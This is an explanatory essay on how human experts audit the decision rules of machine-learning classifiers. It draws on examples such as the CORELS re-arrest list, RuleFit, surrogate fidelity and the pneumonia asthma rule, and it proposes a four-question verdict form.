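# Can a human auditor judge a classifier's decision rules one at a time?

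## Decision rules and what the auditor is asked

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as patients likely or unlikely to die in hospital. Some classifiers consist entirely of if-then statements, known as decision rules. Specialists wrote such rules by hand for the expert systems of the 1980s. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) reports that these rule sets were usually incomplete and performed poorly. Today an algorithm finds the rules in data, and a specialist, acting as auditor, then reads each rule and marks it acceptable or problematic. If a classifier contains no rules, as with a neural network, the auditor can instead read a surrogate, which is a set of rules that imitates the classifier's predictions.

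One much-discussed set of rules predicts whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints it in full. In plain words:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
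4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS, an algorithm developed by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, produced the list from records of people in Broward County, Florida. Their 2017 paper, *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describes the outcome as a new criminal charge within two years, whereas Rudin describes it as an arrest. An auditor should know whether the data record charges or arrests, since not every arrest ends in a charge.

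Take the rule about young men. Its conditions are "male" and "aged 18 to 20", and its prediction is arrest. The people who meet both conditions form the rule's subgroup. Coverage is the share of all cases that fall in the subgroup, and empirical risk is how often the outcome occurs there in the data. (Machine-learning papers also use "empirical risk" for a model's average error on its training data, which is a different thing.)

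An auditor who sees only a rule's predicted label can't tell what share of the people it covers faced a new charge. CORELS gives each rule whichever label produces fewer errors on the training data, so "predict arrest" can describe a subgroup in which 51% of people faced a new charge or one in which 95% did. The share across all the Broward data was 46%, so a subgroup at 51% would be close to average.

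A rule can be readable without being accurate. The lists that CORELS found were right on 66.5% of test cases on average, so a list whose every line looks sensible can still be wrong about one person in three. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that draws on more than 130 factors, was right on 66.0% of the same people, and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right on about 54%. Rudin concludes that the proprietary model has no advantage over the readable one, which seems fair on these numbers.

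### Three forms of rule model

The re-arrest model is a rule list, which means the first rule that applies to a person decides the case. The rule about more than three priors therefore applies only to people who match none of the rules above it. This excludes only the men aged 18 to 20, because nobody has both "two or three" and "more than three" priors. Reordering the three rules would not change the predictions, since all three predict arrest.

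Reading a rule without the ones before it makes a large difference in another list from Angelino and colleagues, which predicts whether New York police will find a weapon on someone they stop. The list predicts a weapon if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object; otherwise, no weapon if the stop took place outdoors; otherwise, a weapon. Read alone, the second rule seems to predict no weapon for everyone stopped outdoors, including people stopped for a suspicious object. The last line is even easier to overlook, and it predicts a weapon for every remaining person stopped indoors.

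An auditor can measure the effect of rule order when a list comes with its numbers. In *Falling Rule Lists*, Wang and Rudin (2014) built a list for 961 breast masses seen on mammograms, with the rules ordered from highest to lowest risk.

| Rule, in order | Cases | Coverage | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shape, age 60 or over | 230 | 23.9% | 85.2% |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin, age 45 or over | 64 | 6.7% | 78.1% |
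| Ill-defined margin, age 60 or over | 39 | 4.1% | 69.2% |
| Irregular shape | 153 | 15.9% | 63.4% |
| Lobular shape, density 2 or more | 63 | 6.6% | 39.7% |
| Round shape, age 60 or over | 46 | 4.8% | 26.1% |
| Everything else | 366 | 38.1% | 10.4% |

A radiologist asked to judge the line "irregular shape: 63.4% malignant" will probably think of irregular masses in general. But earlier rules have already decided the older patients with irregular masses and some of the middle-aged ones. With those patients included, the counts in the table imply that irregular masses make up at least 40% of the data and that between 74% and 79% of them are malignant. The radiologist might therefore object that 63.4% is too low, even though it is correct for the cases that reach this rule. Coverage and empirical risk in a rule list therefore have to refer to the cases a rule decides. Angelino and colleagues'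 notation has one measure for all cases that meet a condition and another for those that meet it "in the context of" the earlier rules.

A decision tree avoids this problem. It starts with one test, such as whether age is above some value, and each answer leads to a further test until the case reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a prediction. Every path from the top to a leaf is a rule, and each case follows exactly one path. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows a small tree for household income that four such rules describe completely. Rule lists and trees can always be converted into each other, but the rules in a tree are longer because each path spells out the exclusions for the auditor. For example, the rule about priors would read "more than three priors, and not a man aged 18 to 20".

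In a rule ensemble, several rules can apply to the same case, and the model adds up their weights. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies both a decision tree and a rule ensemble to donor kidneys. Each kidney lands in exactly one leaf of the tree but may satisfy several of the ensemble's rules, which were taken from a random forest, a large collection of trees. No single rule in an ensemble decides a case, so a verdict on one rule is harder to interpret than a verdict on a line of the re-arrest list.

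### How RuleFit produces rules

Much of the research in which experts judge rules uses RuleFit, a three-step ensemble method that Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*.

It begins by growing many small decision trees, each on a different random part of the training data. Each new tree slightly corrects the errors of the earlier trees. The trees vary in size on purpose, because a tree with two leaves can produce only one-condition rules, and rules that combine conditions require larger trees.

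Next, the method turns the trees into rules. Each point below the top of a tree gives one rule, made of the conditions on the path down to it, so a tree with five leaves gives eight rules. (Gennatas and colleagues use only the complete paths to the leaves, which would give five.) Each rule becomes an indicator variable, which is 1 for a case that meets all the conditions and 0 for any other. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, a study of children in intensive care, gives the example "age < 10 years & respiratory rate < 30". A six-year-old who takes 25 breaths a minute gets a 1, and a twelve-year-old gets a 0 at any breathing rate.

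At this stage there are far too many rules to read. The last step is a regression that finds a weight for each rule:

score = intercept + Σ (weight of rule × indicator of rule)

An ordinary regression would choose the weights that fit the training data best. RuleFit uses the lasso, which minimises the error on the training data plus a penalty:

error + λ × Σ |weight of rule|

The penalty grows with the absolute size of every weight, so a rule that adds little to the accuracy gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. A larger λ leaves fewer rules. The analyst sets λ by trying several values and checking the predictions on data that the regression did not use.

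In an invented example, a model has an intercept of −2 and two rules, with weights of +1 and −0.5. If both rules apply to a patient, the score is −1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 18%. If only the rule with the positive weight applies, the score is −1 and the probability is about 27%. A weight measures what a rule adds to the score given the other rules, not the empirical risk of its subgroup. A subgroup with many deaths can therefore have a rule with a small or even negative weight if overlapping rules already account for those deaths.

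The reduction is often large. Gennatas and colleagues went from about 2,000 candidate rules to 126. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, which describes an intensive-care warning system, reports a cut from 3,198 to 389. In Friedman and Popescu's setup, the regression penalizes rules more heavily if they cover very few cases or nearly all of them. This makes the model more stable, but it also makes rules about rare conditions less likely to reach the auditor.

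### Why review rules and not cases

The main reason to review rules instead of individual patients is that it takes less work. Gennatas and colleagues had records of 24,508 intensive-care patients, with 17 variables each. They showed fifteen clinicians 126 rules, each with a handful of variables, and asked how the risk of death in each rule's subgroup compared with that of all patients. The clinicians took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a rule. At that pace, one clinician would need more than 130 hours to review every patient. In the kidney study by Pollack and colleagues, 113 rules account for the recommendations for 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys.

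For tables of meaningful variables, a short set of rules seems to predict nearly as well as the model it came from. Liu and colleagues extracted rules from a model of household income, using their own method, which shortens rules as well as selecting them. The full model has 500 trees, which amount to 32,000 rules, and explains 55% of the variation in income among people it was not trained on. Ten extracted rules explain 50%, while the single small tree explains 28%. In the intensive-care data, RuleFit had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest. This won't hold for every dataset, and for images or free text there may be no inputs from which anyone could build a readable rule.

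An auditor who judges a rule judges an average over a subgroup, so they lose detail about how its members differ.

This leaves open whether an expert can judge a single rule correctly, and what we could learn about the classifier from correct verdicts.

A single rule is hard to judge because a pattern can be real in the data and still be a bad guide to action, like the finding that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Angelino and colleagues say that their lists are predictive, not causal, and that nobody should base policy on them. "Is this rule correct?" can therefore mean "Does this pattern exist in the records?" or "Should someone act on it?", and an expert may well answer the two differently. Nearly all the experiments on how well experts evaluate rules come from medicine, so the error rates may not apply to judges or loan officers.

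To learn part of what correct verdicts show, researchers can remove or weaken the rules that experts rejected and measure whether the classifier improves. They usually measure this with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 means chance. When positives are rare, a high AUC can make a model look better than it is. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* reports "deceptively high" values for models whose average precision never passed 10%. A test under distribution shift is often more informative, because misleading rules can be useful on the data that produced them and fail elsewhere. Distribution shift means that the data on which the classifier is used differ from its training data, for instance because a hospital has changed how it records heart rate.

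Kaestner's lecture slides, *Interpretability and Explainability*, present the re-arrest list under the question of whether the model is fair. The list does not mention race, and CORELS left race out of its optimal lists even when the researchers offered it as an input. Yet among people who were not charged again, the CORELS lists wrongly predicted a new charge much more often for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6. An auditor could approve every line, report truthfully that none refers to race, and still miss this gap, because it appears only in the error rates of the whole list.

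Even the wording of a rule can mislead a reader about which inputs determine a prediction. *No silver bullet* constructs a rule list with five yes-or-no inputs that gives a positive result whenever the first two are "yes". One rule covers the case where all five are "yes", and other rules cover the cases where the first two are "yes" and any of the remaining three is "no". Someone who read only the first of these rules would assume that all five inputs matter. An auditor who rejects it because it relies on, say, the fourth input has read it accurately, but changing that input would not change the prediction, because another rule would then give the same result.

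## What "acceptable" and "problematic" can mean

An auditor who calls a rule problematic could mean that the pattern isn't really in the data, that it will fail at the hospital or court that uses the classifier, that acting on it would hurt people, or that nobody should base such a decision on those inputs. A developer who is told only that the rule is problematic doesn't know which of these to fix. Four separate questions would be better, partly because different people know the answers.

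| Question | Knowledge it takes | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule hold in the data? | The counts for the subgroup, and how staff recorded each input | Data analysts, with help from the people who keep the records |
| Will it hold where people use the classifier? | How cases, procedures and record-keeping differ between the two places | Staff at the place of use |
| Is it safe to act on? | What causes the outcome, and what the decision would change | Field experts, and researchers who study causes |
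| Is it permitted and fair to use these inputs? | The law, and a view of how to treat people | Lawyers for the law; no single profession for fairness |

There is no reason to keep a rule if its pattern isn't in the data, but finding the pattern there doesn't answer the other three questions.

Checking whether a rule holds in the data is mostly counting, but the person counting has to know how the records were made. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied 14,199 pneumonia patients, 91% of whom had a recorded heart rate of zero. Zero apparently meant that the rate was normal or had not been measured, and the records contain no rates between 40 and 120. An algorithm could easily produce a rule about "heart rate below 40", which would group the healthiest patients with people whose hearts were beating 10 to 30 times a minute.

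Small samples cause a different error. In the same study, the predicted risk falls after age 100. Very few patients were that old, so Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably mild overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted chance variation. They also suggest a genetic explanation involving people who age unusually well. Experts can come up with an explanation for almost any pattern, so it makes sense to count the cases behind a pattern before asking them to explain it.

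A real pattern may still depend on local habits. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test for signs of kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. Doctors presumably don't order the test for patients who look healthy. At a hospital that tests everyone, a missing result might mean only that the laboratory lost the sample. The predicted risk also jumps slightly at age 67, perhaps because many Americans in the 1990s retired at about 65 and their activity and health insurance changed. If that is the reason, the jump should come later where people retire later. A statistician can't discover either problem from the original data alone, but a nurse at a hospital that tests everyone might spot the one with blood tests immediately.

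To judge whether a rule is safe to act on, an auditor has to know what would happen under a different decision, but records only contain what happened under the decisions people made.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a true pattern that would have been dangerous to use comes from the mid-1990s. Researchers at several institutions, with funding from Cost-Effective HealthCare, compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Cooper and colleagues published results from the project in 1997 and 2005, and Caruana and colleagues retold the story in 2015. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems.

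Neural networks were the most accurate method in the comparison. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up one weight per input. Another method, which Ambrosino and colleagues described in 1995, was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

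The rule described the records correctly, though it looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) adds in the lecture slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Both explanations can be true, but a patient whom the hospital sends home loses the benefit of intensive care and may keep only the benefit of arriving early.

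Some arithmetic shows how treatment can reverse the pattern. If every patient either goes to intensive care or goes home, then

death rate = (share in intensive care × death rate there) + (share at home × death rate at home)

In an invented example, 95% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 5% stay at home, where 25% die. Their overall death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. In the 2015 dataset 10.9% of all patients died, so these asthmatics would look safer than average. If the hospital relied on the 6% and sent 95% of them home, their death rate would rise to 24%, assuming nothing else changed. To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs the 25% death rate at home, but the records contain hardly any asthmatics who stayed home from whom to estimate it. Caruana and colleagues point out that it usually isn't ethical to change or randomize patients' care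 to collect better data.

The rule holds in the data. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the 2015 model all found it. Whether it holds at another hospital depends on whether asthmatic patients there also receive early and intensive treatment.

Whether the same rule is safe to act on depends on what it is used for. The asthma rule is acceptable if a hospital wants to estimate how many of next winter's pneumonia patients will die under its usual care, and removing it would make the forecast for asthmatics too high. If the hospital uses the same score to decide whom to admit, the rule is problematic, because asthmatics would lose the treatment that made their scores low.

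As for permission and fairness, few people would object if a doctor asked about asthma before deciding on treatment, but they might well object if the answer led to less care for patients who need more, or if an insurer used it to set premiums.

The researchers decided against the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no easy way to see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It also associated asthma with lower risk, but they could simply change the weight for asthma.

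The worry about hidden patterns was reasonable. The 2015 model also predicts a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease. According to the summary, the 1990s neural network probably contained it too, but the rule learner had produced no rules on either condition. An auditor who judged every rule correctly would have caught the asthma problem but missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

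### Which inputs people consider fair

Fairness is harder to check against records, so researchers have asked the public. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States, 196 of them workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the census. Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

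Nearly all the Mechanical Turk workers accepted the current charges (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). Most rejected education and school behaviour (71%), social life and free time (70%), and the criminal history of family and friends (67%). They split almost evenly on personality (46% fair, 44% unfair). More than half considered five of the ten inputs unfair, although none of the ten was race or sex. By this standard, the re-arrest rule list does well on prior offences, but it also uses age and sex, which the survey did not cover.

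The researchers measured agreement by how widely the answers spread:

agreement = 1 − H / log k, where H = −Σ p log p

Here *k* is the number of possible answers and *p* is the share of people who gave each one. The measure is 1 if everybody gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are spread evenly. With three categories (unfair, neutral, fair), agreement was 0.78 for current charges and 0.14 for personality. It was only 0.29 for education, even though seven in ten people chose the same category. Members of the panel with census-like demographics agreed with each other less than the Mechanical Turk workers did.

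To find out why people disagreed, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also had the respondents rate each input on eight properties. They then estimated how each property changed the odds that a person called the input fair, holding the other properties constant.

| Property of the input | Odds of "fair", per extra point on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| It can cause the person to breach bail | × 1.29 |
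| Someone can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| It is private | × 0.95 |
| Its use can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Its use can harm legally protected groups | No clear effect |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | No clear effect |

Rating an input one point higher for relevance would raise a 50% chance of it being judged "fair" to about 71%. The survey left out the most obvious inputs, so the last two rows don't show that people are indifferent to discrimination. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that found six studies of input features, reports that respondents considered race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health status.

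A single formula based on the eight properties predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgements. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time. So people seem to reason from the properties to fairness in much the same way, but they disagree about the properties, especially the causal ones. Agreement was below 0.5 for every input on all the causal properties, and below 0.2 on the two about protected groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that many disagreements about fairness come from disagreements about facts, which better data might help settle.

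This is encouraging, but probably somewhat too optimistic. Relevance is by far the strongest predictor, and whether something is relevant to a bail decision isn't purely factual. Someone who believes that a court should never hold a man's friends against him may call the friends irrelevant even if he knows that they predict re-arrest. People may also choose factual beliefs that suit their moral views. A separate survey that asked only about the properties produced nearly the same ratings, which suggests that the fairness question did not distort them, but a person can hold a convenient belief without being asked about fairness.

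The way someone explains a decision can also change how fair it seems. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a 2018 study in which people judged decisions less fair when the explanation showed similar cases, especially compared with one that showed which inputs would have to change to get a different result. Two auditors may therefore disagree about whether a rule is fair only because they saw different explanations of it.

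### Inputs that privacy law covers

An auditor can look up whether a law covers an input, although applying the law usually takes a lawyer. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) investigated how often published decision-tree studies use data that privacy law regulates. They narrowed 19,405 records of scholarly articles to 4,686 about decision trees in twelve industries. Only 596 of the abstracts clearly named the model's inputs. They collected 1,749 inputs from those abstracts and used an OpenAI language model to compare them with passages from thirteen legal frameworks in the European Union and the United States.

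The language model confidently matched an input to a law 2,329 times, and the same input could match several laws. A person then checked a sample without seeing the automated labels. The check suggested that about 41.5% of the matches were correct at every step, so Veskoukis and Kalles reduced the total to about 967. Health care accounted for more than half of these. Health data was the largest category, followed by data on behaviour and demographics, with moderate levels of location data, so an auditor who looks only for race and sex would miss most of these matches.

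In this study, "regulated" means that a law attaches duties to the use, disclosure or storage of the data. Using a regulated input can still be lawful and non-discriminatory, and a hospital model that ignored all health data would be useless. The method misses every study that names its inputs only in the main text, but an auditor can still conclude from the figures that even harmless-looking inputs deserve a legal check.

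### How lay and expert auditors reason about fairness

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) looked at how ordinary people audit whole systems. They asked 110 participants (their methods section counts 130 responses) to each judge up to three of thirteen public-sector systems, such as one that allocates public housing. The participants, online workers who had passed a short test on AI bias, rated how risky a mistake would be and named the groups that the system might harm.

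Their answers were not arbitrary. They gave immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.33 out of 5 and the optimization of renewable energy 3.20. Most participants (81.5%) named at least one of the groups the researchers expected, but the average participant named only about half of them. Participants were good at noticing race and national origin but much worse at noticing age, gender and parental status. The researchers wrote the "expert" answers themselves, so the gap may partly reflect the researchers' own views. The instructions also featured a fictional social worker who cared about housing and employment, which may have steered participants towards such concerns.

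Among these participants, 87.3% agreed that algorithms should sometimes consider people's backgrounds to make fairer and more inclusive decisions. This seems to conflict with the finding that people consider race an unfair input. Perhaps they accept the use of race when the aim is to correct a disadvantage, but not when the effect is to add one. If so, an auditor can't judge whether an input is fair without knowing which way the rule pushes the decision.

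Specialists need the same kind of judgement when software flags a rule for them. Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti (2025), in *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, present a prototype for reviewing a classifier that withholds predictions if they look unfair. The software finds rules in the classifier's predictions and divides their conditions into sensitive ones, such as race, and "legally grounded" ones, such as education. It then calculates

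difference = share with the outcome in the subgroup − share among people who meet only the legally grounded conditions

In the worked example, the classifier predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a Master's degree and for 30% of other people with the same degree. This difference of 0.6 is large enough for the software to flag the subgroup.

An expert still has to decide whether the difference is justified. One flagged prediction concerns a married woman in her fifties who works in medical services. The software compares her with similar white men, but some of them differ from her in age and occupation. The expert must judge whether these differences account for the men's higher predicted incomes. Lenders and colleagues demonstrate the tool without testing how well experts make this decision. Somebody also had to classify working hours as a legally grounded condition beforehand,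 a choice the expert may never see. With that classification in place, the comparison can't show whether women work fewer hours because of unfair treatment.

### Why field experts have no special authority on fairness

We trust lung specialists about pneumonia because they are trained and others can check their predictions against what happens to patients. No comparable check exists for whether a court may count a defendant's friends against him. A criminologist can estimate how much accuracy the court would lose by ignoring his friends, but whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to public safety and to judging people by their own conduct. The criminologist's view on that counts for no more than anyone else's, including that of the defendants affected by the decision.

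Professions have their own ethics, and doctors who have watched patients suffer after a refusal of care know something that outsiders don't. But that knowledge is mostly about consequences, and a panel of patients who heard the same evidence could reasonably weigh it differently.

The better reply is that value judgements still need the expert's facts. Two findings support this: people in the bail survey disagreed widely about what causes what, and participants in the lay audits missed about half the groups that the researchers had expected. A citizen who objects to the asthma rule because it "discriminates against asthmatics" is sensible to reject it for admissions, but the reason is incomplete. The same citizen would probably also reject the rule for forecasting, where it does no harm.

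It therefore seems best for the field expert to state how reliable the input is, whether it causes the outcome, and who would gain or lose from its use. Someone with legal or public responsibility would then decide whether that use is acceptable, and the record would show who decided.

### A verdict form

A form can record these answers separately. A simple way to combine them is to call a rule problematic if any answer is a clear "no", undecided if an essential answer is missing, and acceptable otherwise. The kidney study by Pollack and colleagues also uses three outcomes. The three examples below turn parts of the 2015 pneumonia model into if-then rules, all intended for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit.

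If blood urea nitrogen is above 50, predict a higher risk of death. Verdict for admission: acceptable.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold in the data? | Yes | Predicted risk is higher from 50 to 200 | Model fitted to the patient records | High |
| Will it hold where people use the classifier? | Probably | High values can indicate serious illness anywhere | Medical knowledge; no test at the new hospital | Medium |
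| Is it safe to act on? | Yes | It directs sicker patients towards care | Medical knowledge | High |
| Is it permitted and fair? | Probably | The test serves the patient's own treatment | Legal check still to come | Medium |

Treatment may have distorted this pattern too. But if doctors treated patients with high values more aggressively, the records would make those patients look safer than they are, which would further strengthen the case for admitting them.

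If the patient has a history of asthma, predict a lower risk of death. Verdict for admission: problematic.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold in the data? | Yes | Fewer asthmatic patients died | Three kinds of model found the pattern | High |
| Will it hold where people use the classifier? | Only under similar care | Intensive treatment lowered the risk | Account of the 1990s project | Medium |
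| Is it safe to act on? | No | Patients would lose the care that protected them | Knowledge of asthma and of past treatment | High |
| Is it permitted and fair? | The input, probably; this effect, no | Sicker patients would receive less care | A value judgement that the hospital should confirm | Medium |

For forecasting deaths under current care, the auditor would fill in a second form, and the answer on safety would change to "yes".

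If the patient has a history of chest pain, predict a lower risk of death. Verdict for admission: undecided.

| Question | Answer | Reason | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold in the data? | Yes | The model gives these patients a lower risk | The 2015 model | Medium |
| Will it hold where people use the classifier? | Unknown | It may depend on how quickly patients receive care | No comparison between hospitals | Low |
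| Is it safe to act on? | Unknown | Earlier or more aggressive care may explain it | A suspicion, by analogy with asthma | Low |
| Is it permitted and fair? | The input, probably; the effect is unknown | Doctors already ask about chest pain | Depends on the answer about safety | Low |

Caruana and colleagues suspect this rule has the same flaw as the asthma rule, but call for further investigation before anyone removes it. The auditor could ask the hospital how soon patients with a history of chest pain arrived and how many went to intensive care. If these patients arrived no earlier than others and received no more treatment, the pattern would need a different explanation.

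## Preparing the rules for review

Before an auditor can fill in forms like these, an analyst has to choose the rules and decide how to present them. An auditor who judges every rule correctly still learns little about the classifier if the rules approximate its behavior poorly, or if the display makes "at least six potassium tests" look like a potassium level of six.

### The classifier's own rules or a surrogate's

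When the classifier is a rule list or a decision tree, the auditor is judging rules that the classifier uses. If the rules instead come from a surrogate model of a neural network, the auditor's verdict applies to the network only where the two models agree.

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) describes one way to build a surrogate. The analyst estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data and draws artificial cases from that distribution. The original model then predicts a class for each case, and an algorithm fits a rule list to those predictions. The algorithm does not use the true outcomes, because the list should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. The artificial cases show how the model treats inputs that are missing from the training data, and the analyst can create as many as the algorithm needs.

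Fidelity is then a simple count:

fidelity = cases on which the surrogate and the model agree / all cases

Ming and colleagues used rule lists to imitate neural networks and support vector machines, another type of classifier that is hard to read, on seven public datasets. Average fidelity ranged from 87% to 98%. Increasing the number of artificial cases generally raised fidelity but also made the rule lists much longer.

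Even at 95% fidelity, the surrogate and the network disagree on 500 of 10,000 patients. If 300 of the patients have asthma, the surrogate could disagree with the network on all of them and still match it on 98% of the others. If the network gives asthmatics a low risk and the surrogate gives them a high one, the auditor would approve a sensible rule about asthma, and the hospital would go on using a network that recommends sending asthmatics home.

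Fidelity is even less informative when one prediction is rare. If a network flags 5% of patients as high-risk, a surrogate that predicts "low risk" for every patient has 95% fidelity but gives the auditor nothing to review.

It helps to calculate fidelity for each rule separately. The display by Ming and colleagues does this for rule lists and colours a rule green if its fidelity is above 80%. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) does it for every node in a surrogate tree. But this could still miss the asthmatics. If one rule covers 3,000 patients, including all 300 asthmatics, and the surrogate matches the network only on the other 2,700, the rule's fidelity is 90% and it is coloured green. An analyst who calculated fidelity for asthmatics alone would get 0%, but would have to think of asthma first. It therefore makes sense to ask the field expert which groups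 to check before anyone fits the surrogate.

A surrogate can also make the right predictions from the wrong inputs. If nearly everyone in a postcode belongs to the same ethnic group, a surrogate could use postcode where the model uses ethnicity, and the predictions would hardly differ. An auditor checking whether the model's inputs are permitted would then judge the wrong input. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared twelve ways of turning a random forest into something readable, on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 benchmark datasets. No method was best at everything, but for classification, inTrees, which extracts and shortens the forest's rules, had the best overall results on the benchmarks. In the simulations, the method that came closest to the forest's own use of variables picked the tree that differed least, on average, from all the others.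 Such a tree may be too deep to read, and some of its splits may rest on noise. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions aren't enough to explain a forest.

The gap can be wide when software translates a model's internal rules into medical language. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that condenses each patient's record into 16 to 128 numbers with no medical meaning. They found rules in those numbers, then imitated each rule with a small decision tree fitted on the inputs that most influenced the numbers. One rule for heart disease had an AUC of 0.99 before translation and 0.73 after. The readable version predicts disease if the patient's maximum heart rate is above 149 and their ST depression, a change in the heart tracing, is at most 1.4.

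A cardiologist would probably object that both conditions usually point away from heart disease. Since the translated rule still did better than chance on test patients, the "disease" and "no disease" labels may have been swapped in the data. A readable rule makes such a problem much easier to notice. But an auditor who judges the translation learns little about the original rule, which was far more accurate.

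The translation predicted better than the original on most of the other datasets, and for 67 of the 80 rules overall. A translation that does much better than the original can't be the same rule either. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues describe the translated rules as independently trained trees, so an auditor who approves one has approved a small new classifier rather than the original rule.

### Rules taken from a tree ensemble

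RuleFit thins out the rules of a tree ensemble with a penalty on their weights. Liu and colleagues instead let the analyst set a limit, *K*, and look for the rules and weights that minimise

Σ (outcome − prediction)² + (1/γ) × Σ (weight of rule)²

while using at most *K* rules. The second term discourages large weights, and a smaller γ does so more strongly. A rule can end at any point in a tree, so the method can drop the last conditions of a long rule and keep the rest. Once it has picked a rule, it can't also pick a longer version that continues further down the same tree. This spares the auditor some near-duplicates.

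One of their examples predicts how many days a patient will stay in intensive care, using 21,023 admissions and 217 inputs. Among patients not used for training, an ensemble of 1,000 trees explained 32% of the variation, ten extracted rules explained 31%, and a single tree explained 21%. Across 25 other datasets, keeping only ten rules lost a median of about 10% of the variation that the full ensemble explained.

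These numbers measure accuracy, not fidelity to the ensemble. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights to the patients' actual lengths of stay rather than to the ensemble's predictions, and two equally accurate models can disagree about individual patients. This doesn't matter if the hospital uses the ten rules, because the auditor has reviewed the model in use. But if it keeps the 1,000 trees, which contain up to 8,000 rules, the auditor has reviewed a different model that happens to predict about as well. Using the ten rules would be simpler, given how little accuracy they lose.

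As with RuleFit, rules about rare groups are the easiest to lose. A rule that covers 30 of 21,000 patients barely changes the total error, so a method limited to ten rules will nearly always leave it out, even if it is badly wrong about those 30.

### Rules that an expert can read alone

To judge a rule in an ordered list such as the mammography one, an auditor has to remember the rules above it, which is possible with five rules but not with two hundred. Some rule sets also have an unwritten order, because most methods settle conflicts between rules by following the one with the better quality score. For example, a long flight in a storm might match both a rule that predicts delays in storms and a rule that predicts that flights of more than ten hours will be on time.

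Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, used what they call a "truly unordered" rule set, developed in Leiden. If one rule applies to a patient, the predicted risk is the share of patients in that rule's subgroup who had the outcome. If several apply, the method pools the subgroups:

risk = patients with the outcome in any of the subgroups / patients in any of the subgroups

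The learning algorithm favours sets in which overlapping rules have similar risks, so it makes little difference which of them the auditor looks at. The percentage beside a rule refers to everyone who meets its conditions, whatever the other rules are.

The researchers applied the method to 12,172 admissions at Leiden University Medical Center between 2011 and 2020, with 550 inputs for each. They wanted to predict which patients would need intensive or medium care again within seven days of moving to a general ward. This happened in 6.7% of cases. The algorithm found five rules.

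| Rule | Patients | Readmission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest urea 12.1 or more, and median breathing rate 23.5 or more in the last 24 hours | 494 | 22.3% |
| Slowest blood-clotting time 43.1 or more, and mean urea above 16.3 | 548 | 19.9% |
| Mean white-cell count 20.8 or more in the last 24 hours | 464 | 16.2% |
| At least six potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and no heart or chest surgery before admission | 1,979 | 13.1% |
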